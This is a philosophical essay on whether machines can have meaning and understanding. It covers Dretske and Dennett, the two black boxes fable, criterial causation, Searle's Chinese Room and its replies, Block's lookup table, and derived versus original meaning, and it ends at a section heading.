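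The builder dealt with the meaning, but the machine itself did not. Dretske drew this distinction in *Machines and the mental* (1985), an address to the American Philosophical Association. In the passages quoted by Dennett (1988) in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dretske said that he lacked many specialized skills but nothing that a rational agent must have, while even the most sophisticated computers of the day lacked something essential. They manipulate symbols but have "no access, so to speak, to the meaning of these symbols". Dretske argued that if the symbols mean something only because people use them to communicate, their meaning is irrelevant to what the machine is doing.

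Some circuits have two inputs and output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. If engineers let high stand for 1 and low for 0, such a circuit computes AND, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they let high stand for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit computes OR, because it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The voltages are the same in both cases, so the circuit's logical meaning, like the meaning of the soprano's words, makes no causal difference to them.

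Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, argued that computers do not even do arithmetic, because they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have given numerical meanings. In his view, the impulses would be information only if they mattered to whatever is manipulating them.

Daniel Dennett thinks this contrast makes people seem more capable than they are. He calls a machine that works only by the form of its signals a *syntactic engine*. A *semantic engine* would respond directly to what the signals mean, and he doesn't think anything could do that. In his *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), he writes that a brain can only approximate the responsiveness to meaning that we assume in everyday talk about minds. But evolution can design brains that, over the long run, reliably do what a semantic engine would do, so he describes brains as "syntactic engines that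 can mimic the competence of semantic engines".

An engine can mimic something that can't exist, just as a wheel can approximate a perfect circle. No wheel is perfectly circular, but engineers can still say how close one comes. The harder question for Dennett is whether meaning has any causal effect in an engine that merely behaves as if it did.

### The two black boxes

Dennett's fable of the two black boxes bears on this. It began as an impromptu answer to a talk Kim gave at Harvard in November 1990. In the version Dennett later published in a journal, button *a* on box A turns on a red light on box B, and button *b* turns on a green one. Box B also has an amber light, which never comes on in a few billion trials. When scientists studying the boxes cut the wire between them, the buttons no longer turn on any light. The scientists suppose that *a* sends a low voltage and *b* a high one,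 or that *a* sends one pulse and *b* two.

The 10,000-bit strings on the wire are practically never the same twice, which rules out anything so simple. The scientists then send B some of the strings a second time. Each string turns on the same light as before, but the computer inside B usually goes through different steps, because it keeps a copy of everything it receives. Changing even one bit of a string nearly always turns on the amber light, and so does sending a random string. Box A contains another ordinary computer, which reads a fast internal clock whenever somebody presses a button. This explains why the strings vary so much, but not what all the strings that turn on the red light have in common. The scientists also discover that roughly one press in a billion gives the wrong colour.

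The builders, Al and Bo, finally explain the machines. Each had spent years filling a computer with facts, from baseball statistics to the histories of nations, and had grown bored with the result. Al's machine sends a true sentence for *a* and a false one for *b*. Bo's machine translates the English sentence into its own language, Swedish Lisp, before checking it. The amber light means that the string isn't a proper English sentence, which is why tampering turns it on. The rare wrong colours presumably come from sentences on which the two databases disagree.

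The true sentence "Whales don't fly", for instance, gives red, and the false sentence "New York is the capital of Spain" gives green. Philosophers in the fable find a sentence meaning that B has received it fewer than 101 times, which gives red the first hundred times and green from then on. The bits on the wire are the same every time, but the light changes when the sentence stops being true.

Red strings are fairly short English sentences that B's database counts as true. Calling them simply the true strings would be less accurate, because the databases contain some mistakes and a very long truth wouldn't fit into 10,000 bits. But the better description still mentions truth, and nobody in the fable manages to state the regularity without that word or one like it.

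The fable is a very good argument that the explanation needs the word "true", but a weaker argument, against Kim, that truth is a cause. Some of the fable's philosophers insist that pressing *a* causes the red light as surely as turning a key starts a car. Kim could agree, because a finger on a button is a physical cause. The dispute is about which property of the string turns on the light. Kim could say that each string does so through its bits, and that "true" is a convenient way for people to sort the strings.

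If Spain really did move its capital to New York, the green light would keep flashing for that sentence until somebody corrected the database. Truth affects the light only through what Al and Bo typed in years earlier, which they entered because they believed it. In Dretske's terms, truth is therefore a structuring cause at best.

Al and Bo reasonably ask anyone disappointed by this what they would have concluded if the scientists had opened the boxes and found the two of them inside, sending and checking the sentences by hand. Most people would say that truth, or at least what Bo believed to be true, was controlling the lights. Dennett replies that putting people in the boxes can't make such a difference, because Bo's brain is a syntactic engine too. Dretske would presumably answer that it does, because Bo learned what the sentences mean and the computer didn't.

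### Neurons with conditions for firing

Neuroscientists run into Kim's problem, that the parts seem to do everything. They can make chosen neurons in an animal sensitive to light, switch them on with a flash and watch the animal eat or flee, even when the situation doesn't call for it. Potter and Mitchell argue that these experiments identify only a triggering cause of the behaviour. They oppose what they call the "driving" view, on which each neuron sets off the next and talk of what the animal believes adds nothing to the explanation.

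Their alternative comes from the neuroscientist Peter Tse, who introduced the term *criterial causation* in 2013. A neuron fires only when its inputs meet certain conditions, which depend on the strength of its connections and on its own electrical state. Changing these conditions can change whether the neuron fires, even if the inputs stay the same, so the conditions are among the causes of its firing. Learning changes them slowly, and attention can change them within milliseconds.

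A hypothetical neuron has five inputs and fires if at least three are active within ten milliseconds. Each input is either active or silent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Ten have exactly three active inputs, five have four and one has all five, so 16 combinations make the neuron fire. If its threshold rises to four, only six do. An experimenter who knew everything about the inputs but nothing about the threshold could not predict whether the neuron would fire.

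Potter and Mitchell used this feature of neurons against Kim in 2022. Call the firing X, and let A be the pattern "at least three inputs are active". On any occasion when A occurs, a specific set of active inputs realizes it. Let A′ be inputs 1, 2 and 3, A″ be inputs 1, 2 and 4, and A‴ be inputs 3, 4 and 5. All three produce X. Suppose A′ occurred. X would still have occurred with A″ or A‴ instead, but not without A. Potter and Mitchell conclude that X depends on the pattern A and not on the detail of A′, so the pattern is the cause.

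The conclusion is a little too strong. If input 3 had been inactive and everything else had been the same, only two inputs would have been active and the neuron would not have fired. So the detail of A′ does matter in some comparisons, because whether X would have happened "without A′" depends on what would have happened instead. The case does show that A fits the effect better. Someone who wants to stop the neuron from firing needs to prevent A, and would be wasting effort by preventing A′ alone.

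Kim could still point out that A′ was enough for X. Potter and Mitchell (2025) reply by distinguishing two ideas of a cause. A ball that breaks a window *produces* the break by transferring energy to the glass. But the break also *depends* on the strength of the glass, which transfers no energy. If causes have to produce their effects, it is natural to think that an effect with one complete cause can't have another. But A and A′ could both be causes of X if causes only have to make a difference.

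Not everyone who takes the difference-making view draws this conclusion. In the version popularized by the philosopher James Woodward, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. But nobody can change a mental state while holding its physical basis fixed. Woodward doesn't think such a test is necessary, while Michael Baumgartner thinks there are no grounds for calling the mental state a cause without it. Dijkstra and de Bruin (2016), in *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference*, found that this disagreement affects what experiments can establish. If Woodward is right, scientists can learn about causes both by changing people's mental states and by stimulating their brains, whereas Baumgartner's view allows only the stimulation studies.

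Rolls (2021) instead argues in *Mind Causality* that the neural events and the mental state happen at the same time and are the same computation at different levels of description, so neither causes the other. On this view, causes operate within a level. M could then cause the robot's next high-level state and P its next physical state, and the two would not compete as Kim describes.

Potter and Mitchell also rely on randomness. Quantum physics gives only probabilities for what particles will do next, and they argue that this leaves room for the organization of the whole system to influence what happens. They probably don't need randomness. The five-input neuron would depend on its pattern in the same way if nothing about it were random, and so would Dennett's box B, in which the scientists could trace every step. The 2025 article also compares brains with computers, whose software constrains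 the flow of electrons, and engineers work hard to keep chance out of that process.

### From a pattern to a meaning

None of this yet involves meaning. In the 2022 paper, Potter and Mitchell take a big step from effect to meaning when they say that two arrangements of inputs that have the same effect on a neuron "mean the same thing to that neuron".

A system can be sensitive to a pattern without being sensitive to a meaning. A coin sorter, for example, accepts a quarter of any year, shiny or scratched, warm or cold. Its response depends on a pattern (the right diameter, thickness, weight and metal), not on the coin's other details. The argument about A′ and A″ therefore applies equally to the sorter. It even applies to the cardboard box in the warehouse, which slides the same way whether a push of 40 newtons comes from a hand or a broom.

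Potter and Mitchell do have something to add, and like Dretske they find it in the past. A bacterium swims towards a food chemical because its ancestors survived by doing so. The chemical therefore means something good to the bacterium, and this explains why the bacterium has a mechanism that detects it. From such cases they conclude that patterns in a nervous system have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean". ("Solely" can't be quite right, since a spike also has to have the electrical properties that affect the next cell.)

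The 2025 article distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Lampreys turn away from a large looming shadow, which could be a predator, and towards a small moving object, which could be food. The shadow has *pragmatic* meaning, which is the usefulness of the response that evolution attached to it. A state has *semantic* meaning, in the article's sense, when it isn't tied to any one response. It is more like a report than a command, and other parts of the brain can use it for whatever they are doing. Its meaning depends on a web of knowledge that the animal has built up by exploring the world.

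For the letter-matcher, "Stop" could have at most pragmatic meaning, whereas the reading robot can also use the note to work out other things. This difference matches the distinction between reliable response and flexible competence fairly well, and a tester can look for it without first settling the causal question.

But an appeal to history doesn't exclude the coin sorter, which has a history too. Dennett describes a drinks machine built to take American quarters that ends up in Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish the two. Once the Panamanian owner picks the machine for its new job, Dennett says, the state that used to mean "quarter" means "quarter-balboa", though nothing inside the machine has changed and it accepts the same discs as before.

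The new meaning doesn't change how the machine treats the next coin, but it might make a difference later. If worthless discs became common, the owner could have engineers improve the sensor, and which discs count as worthless depends on what the machine is for. As with the letter-matcher, meaning would shape the wiring through people who understand it. If the bar stops delivering food, a rat eventually stops pressing it without an engineer's help, because going hungry matters to the rat. Potter and Mitchell make much the same point about organisms in general. Signals have meaning for the whole animal because the whole animal survives or dies, though they leave open whether signals could also have meaning for something that isn't alive.

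### Training as a structuring cause

A neural network falls somewhere between the coin sorter and the rat. Its engineers choose the examples and how to measure errors, but training sets the connections.

A toy version shows how this could recruit a state because of what it indicates. Suppose a robot has two internal states. L is 1 when the letters of "stop" are in view and 0 otherwise. O is 1 when the note is an order to stop and 0 otherwise. (In a real network, training would have to produce O as well, which is the difficult part.) The robot computes a braking score:

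score = w_L × L + w_O × O

Both weights start at zero. The correct score is 1 for an order to stop and 0 for anything else. After each note, the program changes each weight by 0.1 × (correct score − actual score) × the value of its state.

If the only notes in training are "Stop" and "Go", L and O always agree. The first "Stop" raises both weights to 0.1, the second raises them to 0.18, and they eventually settle at 0.5 each. The robot then scores its training notes perfectly. But "Do not stop" and "Arrêtez-vous" both score 0.5, so the robot cannot brake for one and not the other.

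When those two notes are added to the training, "Do not stop" lowers w_L, because L is on when the robot shouldn't brake, and "Arrêtez-vous" raises w_O. As w_L moves towards 0 and w_O towards 1, O comes to control the brakes. O controls them, rather than L, because O indicated orders to stop in training and L did not. Dretske gave the same kind of explanation about the rat. In a real network, researchers can't tell by inspection which state has taken control, so they have to change a state deliberately and see whether the behaviour changes too.

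Dretske seems to have left room for this. Dennett had imagined a robot that guards a hibernating human until the year 2401, making its own plans and learning from its mistakes. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske replied that an artifact could in principle acquire *original* meaning, which is meaning that doesn't come from its users or designers, but that it would have to learn first and so couldn't have such meaning when it was created. His 1985 verdict is therefore less damning for a machine that learns than for one whose symbols get all their meaning from a programmer.

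One objection is that the meaning is still borrowed, because people decide what counts as an error in training. But psychologists also decide what to reward in a rat, so this alone doesn't separate the two cases. The more important difference may be that the rat's hunger doesn't depend on the psychologist, whereas a network's errors are errors only by a measure that somebody chose. What the measure rewards also matters. A language model first learns by predicting text, so training recruits its states because they help to indicate which word comes next. It remains open whether these states also indicate what the text is about, and the answer may differ from one state to another.

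Dennett thought that Dretske's appeal to learning could not work for animals or machines. He took one of his objections from Jerry Fodor, who asked when the learning period is supposed to end, so that a state's meaning is fixed and the state can start to be wrong. Nothing marks that point in a rat. In many neural networks, the model's release more or less marks it, because the developers stop adjusting the weights then. They may start again later, though, and the Panamanian drinks machine suggests that a meaning can shift even if the wiring stays the same.

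Dennett also asked why learning should count when evolution doesn't. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which gets rid of its rivals. The chick has learned nothing, but natural selection shaped its wiring by trial and error, much as learning shapes a rat's. Dretske accepted the consequence that there are no innate beliefs.

That position is awkward for neural networks, because developers can copy them. A company might train one robot for months and then load its weights into a thousand others. The first robot has learned what "Stop" means, if any machine can. On Dretske's strict view, the copies start out without original meaning, although they have the same weights and brake for the same notes. It seems more natural to say that the training explains how all of them are wired, which is roughly what Dennett says about the ancestors of the cuckoo.

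## Two arguments that correct answers are not enough

Anyone who judges understanding by responses alone has to treat the thousand copied robots the same as the one that went through the training. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that this test can fail even when every response is perfect. Searle imagined a person who carries out a program for Chinese conversation without knowing any Chinese. Block imagined a machine that looks up all its replies in a gigantic table. Searle concluded that running a computer program is never enough for understanding, while Block's argument leaves open the possibility that some programs think.

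### Searle in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind.

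Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with English rules for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. All the rules identify symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

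The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. This lets Searle compare two sets of equally good answers from one person. When the man answers in English, he knows that the story is about a hamburger, but when he answers in Chinese, he knows only which squiggle goes with which. Yet he has everything that a computer gets from running the program. If that doesn't give him any understanding of Chinese, Searle argues, it doesn't give the computer any either.

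He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French less well than English and German less well than French. But he thinks the computer understands no Chinese at all, just as his car understands nothing.

The room would do very well on the test with pairs of notes, because Searle's answers would follow the same pattern as a native speaker's. If he is right, a tester could confirm both meaning-invariance and meaning-sensitivity without finding any understanding.

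### From form to content

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, turned the story into an argument with three premises:

1. Computer programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols without mentioning what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor guarantees it.
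4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

(Searle calls form and content *syntax* and *semantics*.) The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than people often suppose. Searle claims that a thinking machine built out of silicon would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and that it couldn't get them just by running a program. He leaves open whether somebody could build such a machine. He also doesn't deny that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines.

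Critics have attacked every premise, though premise 2 least often. Some say that mental contents are an illusion and that brains contain only syntax, but they then have to explain what Searle understands in the English stories that he doesn't understand in the Chinese ones.

Premise 1 is true of a program printed on paper, but less obviously true of a running one. David Chalmers, a philosopher, makes this point with a parody recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The parody's conclusion is wrong because it ignores what happens when somebody carries out the recipe. A running program likewise organizes physical changes in a machine, and those changes have effects. Searle can answer that the effects come from the hardware, which supporters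 of strong AI consider irrelevant. But those supporters only need the *kind* of hardware to be irrelevant, as long as it goes through changes with the right organization.

The Chinese Room is meant to support premise 3. Searle adds that he might get bored and treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while somebody at the window treats them as stock-market predictions. Nothing about the shuffling itself makes one reading correct. The circuit that computes either AND or OR, depending on how engineers label its voltages, is a small example. Alternative readings are much harder to find in a long conversation, though. Somebody could match yesterday's symbols to a game of chess, but under the same matching, today's would almost certainly be illegal moves.

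Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese but deny that this establishes premise 3. They compare the argument with an objection that somebody might have made to James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The objector waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electromagnetic forces can't be enough for light. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is too low to see by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The objector's inability to imagine light as electromagnetic waves therefore doesn't show that it is something else.

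Searle replies that physicists can explain how electromagnetic waves produce the effects of light, whereas symbols as such have no physical powers and can only determine the next step in the program. This is a fair answer to people who think a program in the abstract could be a mind. But *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* calls premise 3 a "simple logical truth", and the Chinese room doesn't show that it is one. The room makes the premise plausible only for one way of organizing a machine, which we picture from an unhelpful position inside it.

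### The systems reply

Many critics reply to Searle that although the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the stores of symbols and the paper he works on. This reply challenges the support for premise 3, because the man's ignorance can't show that form is insufficient for content if something else in the room understands.

Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also finds it hard to take seriously the idea that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone does not.

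The memorizing answer is ingenious, but it relies on a bad inference, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who says that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Most cricketers couldn't solve a tensor equation themselves.

The philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if the people outside asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's own height or breakfast. If the program could also converse in Korean, the Korean answers might express different memories and opinions, and include a claim not to know any Chinese. So if anyone understands these conversations, it isn't Searle, and what he notices about himself is poor evidence of whether anyone does.

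This still doesn't show that somebody understands. An actor playing Hamlet also gives answers that aren't the actor's own, and we don't conclude that there is a Danish prince on the stage who understands English. Searle is right that inferring understanding from the answers alone would assume what defenders of the systems reply need to prove. So neither Searle nor his critics have shown whether the system understands.

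Searle extends his answer to neural networks by imagining a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of one node in the network. None of them knows Chinese, and one man could do all their calculations in sequence, so Searle thinks the network, like the room, doesn't understand Chinese. The same objection applies, because Searle understood English even though no single neuron in his brain did.

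Searle is more persuasive about what the memorized system can't do. The part of the man that handles English connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese connects symbols only with other symbols. If he is hungry, the Chinese part can't help him order lunch, and if somebody holds up a hamburger and asks in Chinese what it is, the rules give him no way to use what he sees. A native speaker could order the lunch and name the hamburger. Even if the system's written answers are perfect, this is a gap in its competence, not only in how the conversation feels to the man.

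### The robot reply

The natural way to fill that gap is to give the computer a body. Defenders of the robot reply imagine a computer controlling a robot that has a camera, arms and legs, and can walk about, hammer in nails and pick up a hamburger. The computer's symbols would then be connected to the things they stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett, Margaret Boden and Stevan Harnad have all endorsed some version of this reply. Its defenders need not reject premise 3, since they can grant that form by itself may well be insufficient for content and argue that the robot has more than form.

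Searle first points out that this concedes his main claim. If a system needs causal connections with the world in order to understand, then running the right program isn't enough, and strong AI is false. He is correct, and the philosopher Tim Crane, who favours a version of the robot reply, accepts the point. But the concession matters little to anyone who wants to know whether a robot could understand an order to stop, because that question is about the whole robot, including its camera and brakes, and not just its program.

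In his second answer, Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules as before, and the camera only gives him more symbols to process. He concludes that the robot has no thoughts about anything and simply moves around as a result of its wiring and program.

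This answer has the same weakness as the memorizing one, but here it is easier to see. If somebody asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might reply that it sees an old friend. If they telephone Searle and ask him in English, he will complain about the same four walls. If the robot destroyed half of Tokyo, nobody would convict Searle of having intended it. He may be a cause of everything the robot does, but he can't report what it perceives or wants, so his ignorance of hamburgers doesn't settle whether the robot is ignorant of them.

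Fodor instead objected that Searle had shown, at most, that a connection running through a little man in the robot's head was the wrong kind of connection. It doesn't follow that every other kind would be wrong too, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which kind was right. This is good logic, but Searle could still ask Fodor to explain what would change if a chip followed the same rules in the man's place. Fodor later argued that a setup with a man in the middle isn't really running the program at all. Searle called that perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received, and it does seem to rule out the example by definition.

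The robot reply also has a problem that doesn't depend on Searle's story. A camera and limbs can't be sufficient, because the letter-matcher has a camera and brakes, and the apple robot has a camera and a gripper. Both are causally connected to the world, but neither knows what it is dealing with. What a system perceives and does must also be connected to how it uses words. If somebody tells a robot in Chinese that the hamburger is on the left-hand plate, it should reach to the left. If it finds that plate empty, it should stop believing what it was told, perhaps say so, and look at the other plate. The robot would then be using what it hears to deal with hamburgers and what it finds to correct what it says about them, neither of which the man with the memorized rules can do.

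Searle considers a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves just like a person. He concedes that if we knew nothing more about it, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think that it had thoughts about the world. But if we discovered that a man inside was following formal rules, he says, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". So Searle treats behaviour as evidence of understanding, but he thinks that knowledge of the mechanism can override that evidence.

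Learning how something produces its words can clearly undermine the belief that it understands them, as with a ventriloquist's dummy. It is less clear why finding formal rules should always have this effect. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing a person's brain cells with chips, each programmed to give the same outputs as the cell it replaced. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn suggested, the person would in all likelihood go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this without contradicting himself, but neither the person's friends nor any test of behaviour could detect when the meaning had gone.

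On balance, the robot reply survives Searle's answers, because the room lacks connections with the world that a Chinese speaker has. But the reply is incomplete, since it leaves open which connections would be enough. This is the problem of grounding. Harnad thinks symbols need grounding in sensing and acting, but he believes that even a grounded robot might lack the *feeling* of understanding.

### Can syntax amount to semantics?

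William Rapaport rejects premise 3 outright. In an article in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), he defines syntax as the properties of the marks in a single system and the relations among them. He defines semantics as relations between two systems, such as a set of words and the set of things they stand for. Syntax therefore seems insufficient for semantics, because it involves only one system. But Rapaport combines the words and the things into a single set, U. The relation between "hamburger" and hamburgers then holds between two members of U, so by his definition it is part of the syntax of U.

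Neither a computer's memory nor a brain can hold an actual hamburger, but Rapaport argues that both can hold a representative of one. When a person sees a hamburger, certain neurons fire. Hearing the word makes other neurons fire, and the brain connects the two patterns. Because both patterns are in one brain, the connection is syntactic in his sense. A computer with a camera could do something similar by connecting an internal state for the word with another for what the camera picks up. Rapaport thus combines the robot reply, which accounts for how the representatives get in, with the systems reply, because the whole system rather than the man makes the connections.

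He also proposes an account of how understanding gets started. People often understand one thing in terms of another, which they must already understand. The chain has to end somewhere, and Rapaport thinks it ends with a system that we understand just by getting used to it. To illustrate this, he introduces some marks with apparently pointless rules. Under one rule, anyone who has written F₃(A, B) and A may write B. Somebody who used the marks for long enough might realize that F₃ works like "if … then", since the marks are ordinary logic in an unfamiliar notation.

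The example is unusually favorable to Rapaport's case, because there may be little more to the meaning of "if … then" than the rules for using it, whereas there is a good deal more to the meaning of "hamburger." The union of words and things also leaves it unclear what T contains. If T contains hamburgers themselves, then U extends beyond the computer, and a program alone can't supply it. If T contains only representatives, something has to make them stand for hamburgers and not, say, for wax copies or patterns of light. Rapaport could appeal to whatever produced the representatives, but that again involves a relation with something outside the system.

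Rapaport's view therefore doesn't refute premise 3 in Searle's sense of "syntax", which is much narrower than Rapaport's, in which even the world has a syntax. It works better as a response to Searle's complaint that a camera only supplies more symbols, since the optic nerve only supplies more nerve signals and people still see hamburgers.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues against a definition that counts a system as intelligent if it can give a sensible reply to whatever anybody says to it, at every stage of a conversation. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason at all, not clever.

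Block's counterexample is a machine that would meet this standard for an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in that time and keeps those in which the second person's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

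The machine has a sensible reply stored for anything the person might say. But it only matches strings, and Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

The table would have to be enormous, because a sensible reply depends on the whole conversation so far. "Why?" needs a different answer after "I'm leaving" than after "Whales don't fly". Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour allows for 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe.

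Even a short conversation is too much. Block also describes a more economical version that stores its conversations as a branching tree, with just one reply to each thing the person might say. If the person makes five remarks, each chosen from the same 10¹⁵ sentences, the number of stored replies is

10¹⁵ + 10³⁰ + 10⁴⁵ + 10⁶⁰ + 10⁷⁵ ≈ 10⁷⁵.

The last term accounts for nearly all of the total. A sixth remark raises the total to about 10⁹⁰, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰, so there would not be enough matter to build a machine that could handle even this short a conversation.

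The table could be built for very restricted conversations. If the warehouse staff could choose from only 1,000 different notes and sent three in a row, the table would need 1,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000,000,000 replies, or about a billion. An ordinary hard disk could hold that many short replies. With ten notes in a row, the number would rise to about 10³⁰.

Block's argument doesn't require the big machine to be feasible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if something could conceivably satisfy it without being intelligent. He can reject that definition without offering his own, just as someone could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without being able to say exactly what life is. The argument implies that two systems could respond identically in every possible conversation even if only one of them was thinking, so internal processing matters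 apart from its effect on the responses.

Block argues that not all programmed machines borrow their intelligence from their programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents helped to produce it. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block thinks the machine's basic problem is its simple processing rather than this borrowing, because it would be just as stupid if the whole table had come about by a cosmic accident. He concedes that he can't say what kind of "richness" the machine lacks. This is a gap in his account, but it hardly matters for a machine that only looks things up.

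The table is also a problem for the robot reply. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such pictures can arrive in a given time, so in principle programmers could list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each. A robot controlled by this table would have working sensors and limbs and act sensibly in every situation, but it would still be looking up every movement. Supporters of the robot reply therefore need to set requirements for the processing between the camera and the limbs, as well as for the connections with the world.

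None of this is a reason to think that any real machine works like Block's. A machine that can converse sensibly about almost anything for an hour can't have stored all the possible conversations, because there are too many, so it must produce at least some of its replies in a way that needs less storage. That method might still be shallow. Block suggests combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like Eliza's, and points out that such a machine would only have to do as well as a normal person, who gets bored and stops listening. So showing that a language model isn't a lookup table rules out one bad explanation of its answers, but researchers still have to find out what it does compute.

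Block thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even if tiny people inside do the manipulating, provided that the causal relations among the system's states mirror those among ours. Searle would say that even these systems have only form. Block's conclusion is more useful for investigating a real machine because it gives a reason to look at how the machine arrives at its answers, whereas if Searle is right, no discovery about the program could be evidence that the machine understands.

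### Does understanding have to be conscious?

Searle's confidence that he understands no Chinese comes from considering what the conversation is like for him. He later made the connection with experience explicit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as writing in 1992 that the mind consists of conscious experiences "right down to the ground". He requires only that a state with a meaning of its own be *potentially* conscious, so on his view people still understand English while they are asleep. But if nothing in a machine could ever be conscious, he thinks nothing in it could have meaning except what people give it.

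Critics reply that someone can understand something without being conscious of understanding it. Searle lists two versions of this objection. In one, he understands Chinese in the room but doesn't know that he does, and in the other, an unconscious part of him understands it. He replies only briefly that neither version accounts for the difference between manipulating symbols and having mental contents.

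The first version is hard to believe. If the people outside passed in a note in Chinese saying that the room was on fire, Searle would look up the symbols, hand back an alarmed reply, and stay where he was, waiting for the next note. Unconscious understanding should affect what a person does, but his would affect only how he handles the symbols. The second version is more plausible if the unconscious part has its own ways of perceiving and acting, as it would in the robot.

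According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett thinks Searle confuses the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce *consciousness* of meaning. The man in the room is a much better example of the second claim than of the first. The encyclopedia adds an example in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but you consciously experience hearing a question about 10 and 14. It seems natural to say that you understood the question despite having the wrong experience, since you answered it correctly and could presumably do so again. Searle's supporters could reply that only some part of your brain understood it, and that you did not.

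The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. If it means conscious grasp, Searle is right that it requires consciousness, but only by definition. If it means flexible competence, he needs an argument beyond the Chinese Room to show that nothing could have the competence without the experience. The philosopher Terence Horgan agrees with Searle that genuine meaning depends on experience, while Chalmers thinks consciousness was the real issue in Searle's argument.

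Asking the machine whether it understands won't help settle the question. The encyclopedia describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words and then, when the questioner brought up Searle, said that it didn't truly understand meaning. People give both kinds of answer to such questions, so a program trained on human writing could produce either one whether or not it had any experiences.

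The difference between competence and experience also matters for moral status, or whether we owe something to a system for its own sake. On many views, a being must be able to feel to have moral status, and a robot might handle orders, complaints and pleas for mercy competently while feeling nothing. Its understanding of "Please don't switch me off" would then not prove that switching it off could harm it.

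## Where a system's states could get their meaning

The robot reply left open which connections with the world would give a machine's states their meaning. Suppose a certain pattern of voltages, H, appears in the reading robot's processor whenever the robot reads "Stop", "Arrêtez-vous" or "That's far enough", and the robot brakes soon afterwards. An engineer drawing a diagram of the processor would probably label H "order to stop". What makes that label right? Would H still mean "order to stop" if nobody had drawn the diagram?

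### Derived and original meaning

An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people write it and read it. It has *derived meaning*, which is meaning that a thing has only because its users or designers give it. Dennett imagines loading the encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. Most people would say that the answers, like the printed pages, mean something only because of how people use them, even if naive users might think they were talking to somebody. A person's private thought that it is raining seems different, because nobody has to interpret it for it to be about rain. It appears to have *original meaning*, which doesn't come from an interpreter.

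Sensors and wheels don't turn derived meaning into original meaning. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey, at the research institute SRI, could perceive its surroundings, interpret sentences, make a plan and carry it out. But as Nunes and Antunes (2024) point out in *Machines of Meaning*, programmers had carefully worked out how Shakey's symbols related to things and to one another. If the reading robot's engineers did the same, H would have only the meaning they gave it.

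In 1990 Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things the words refer to. A theory of original meaning has to explain how symbols become connected to those things.

### What causes the state

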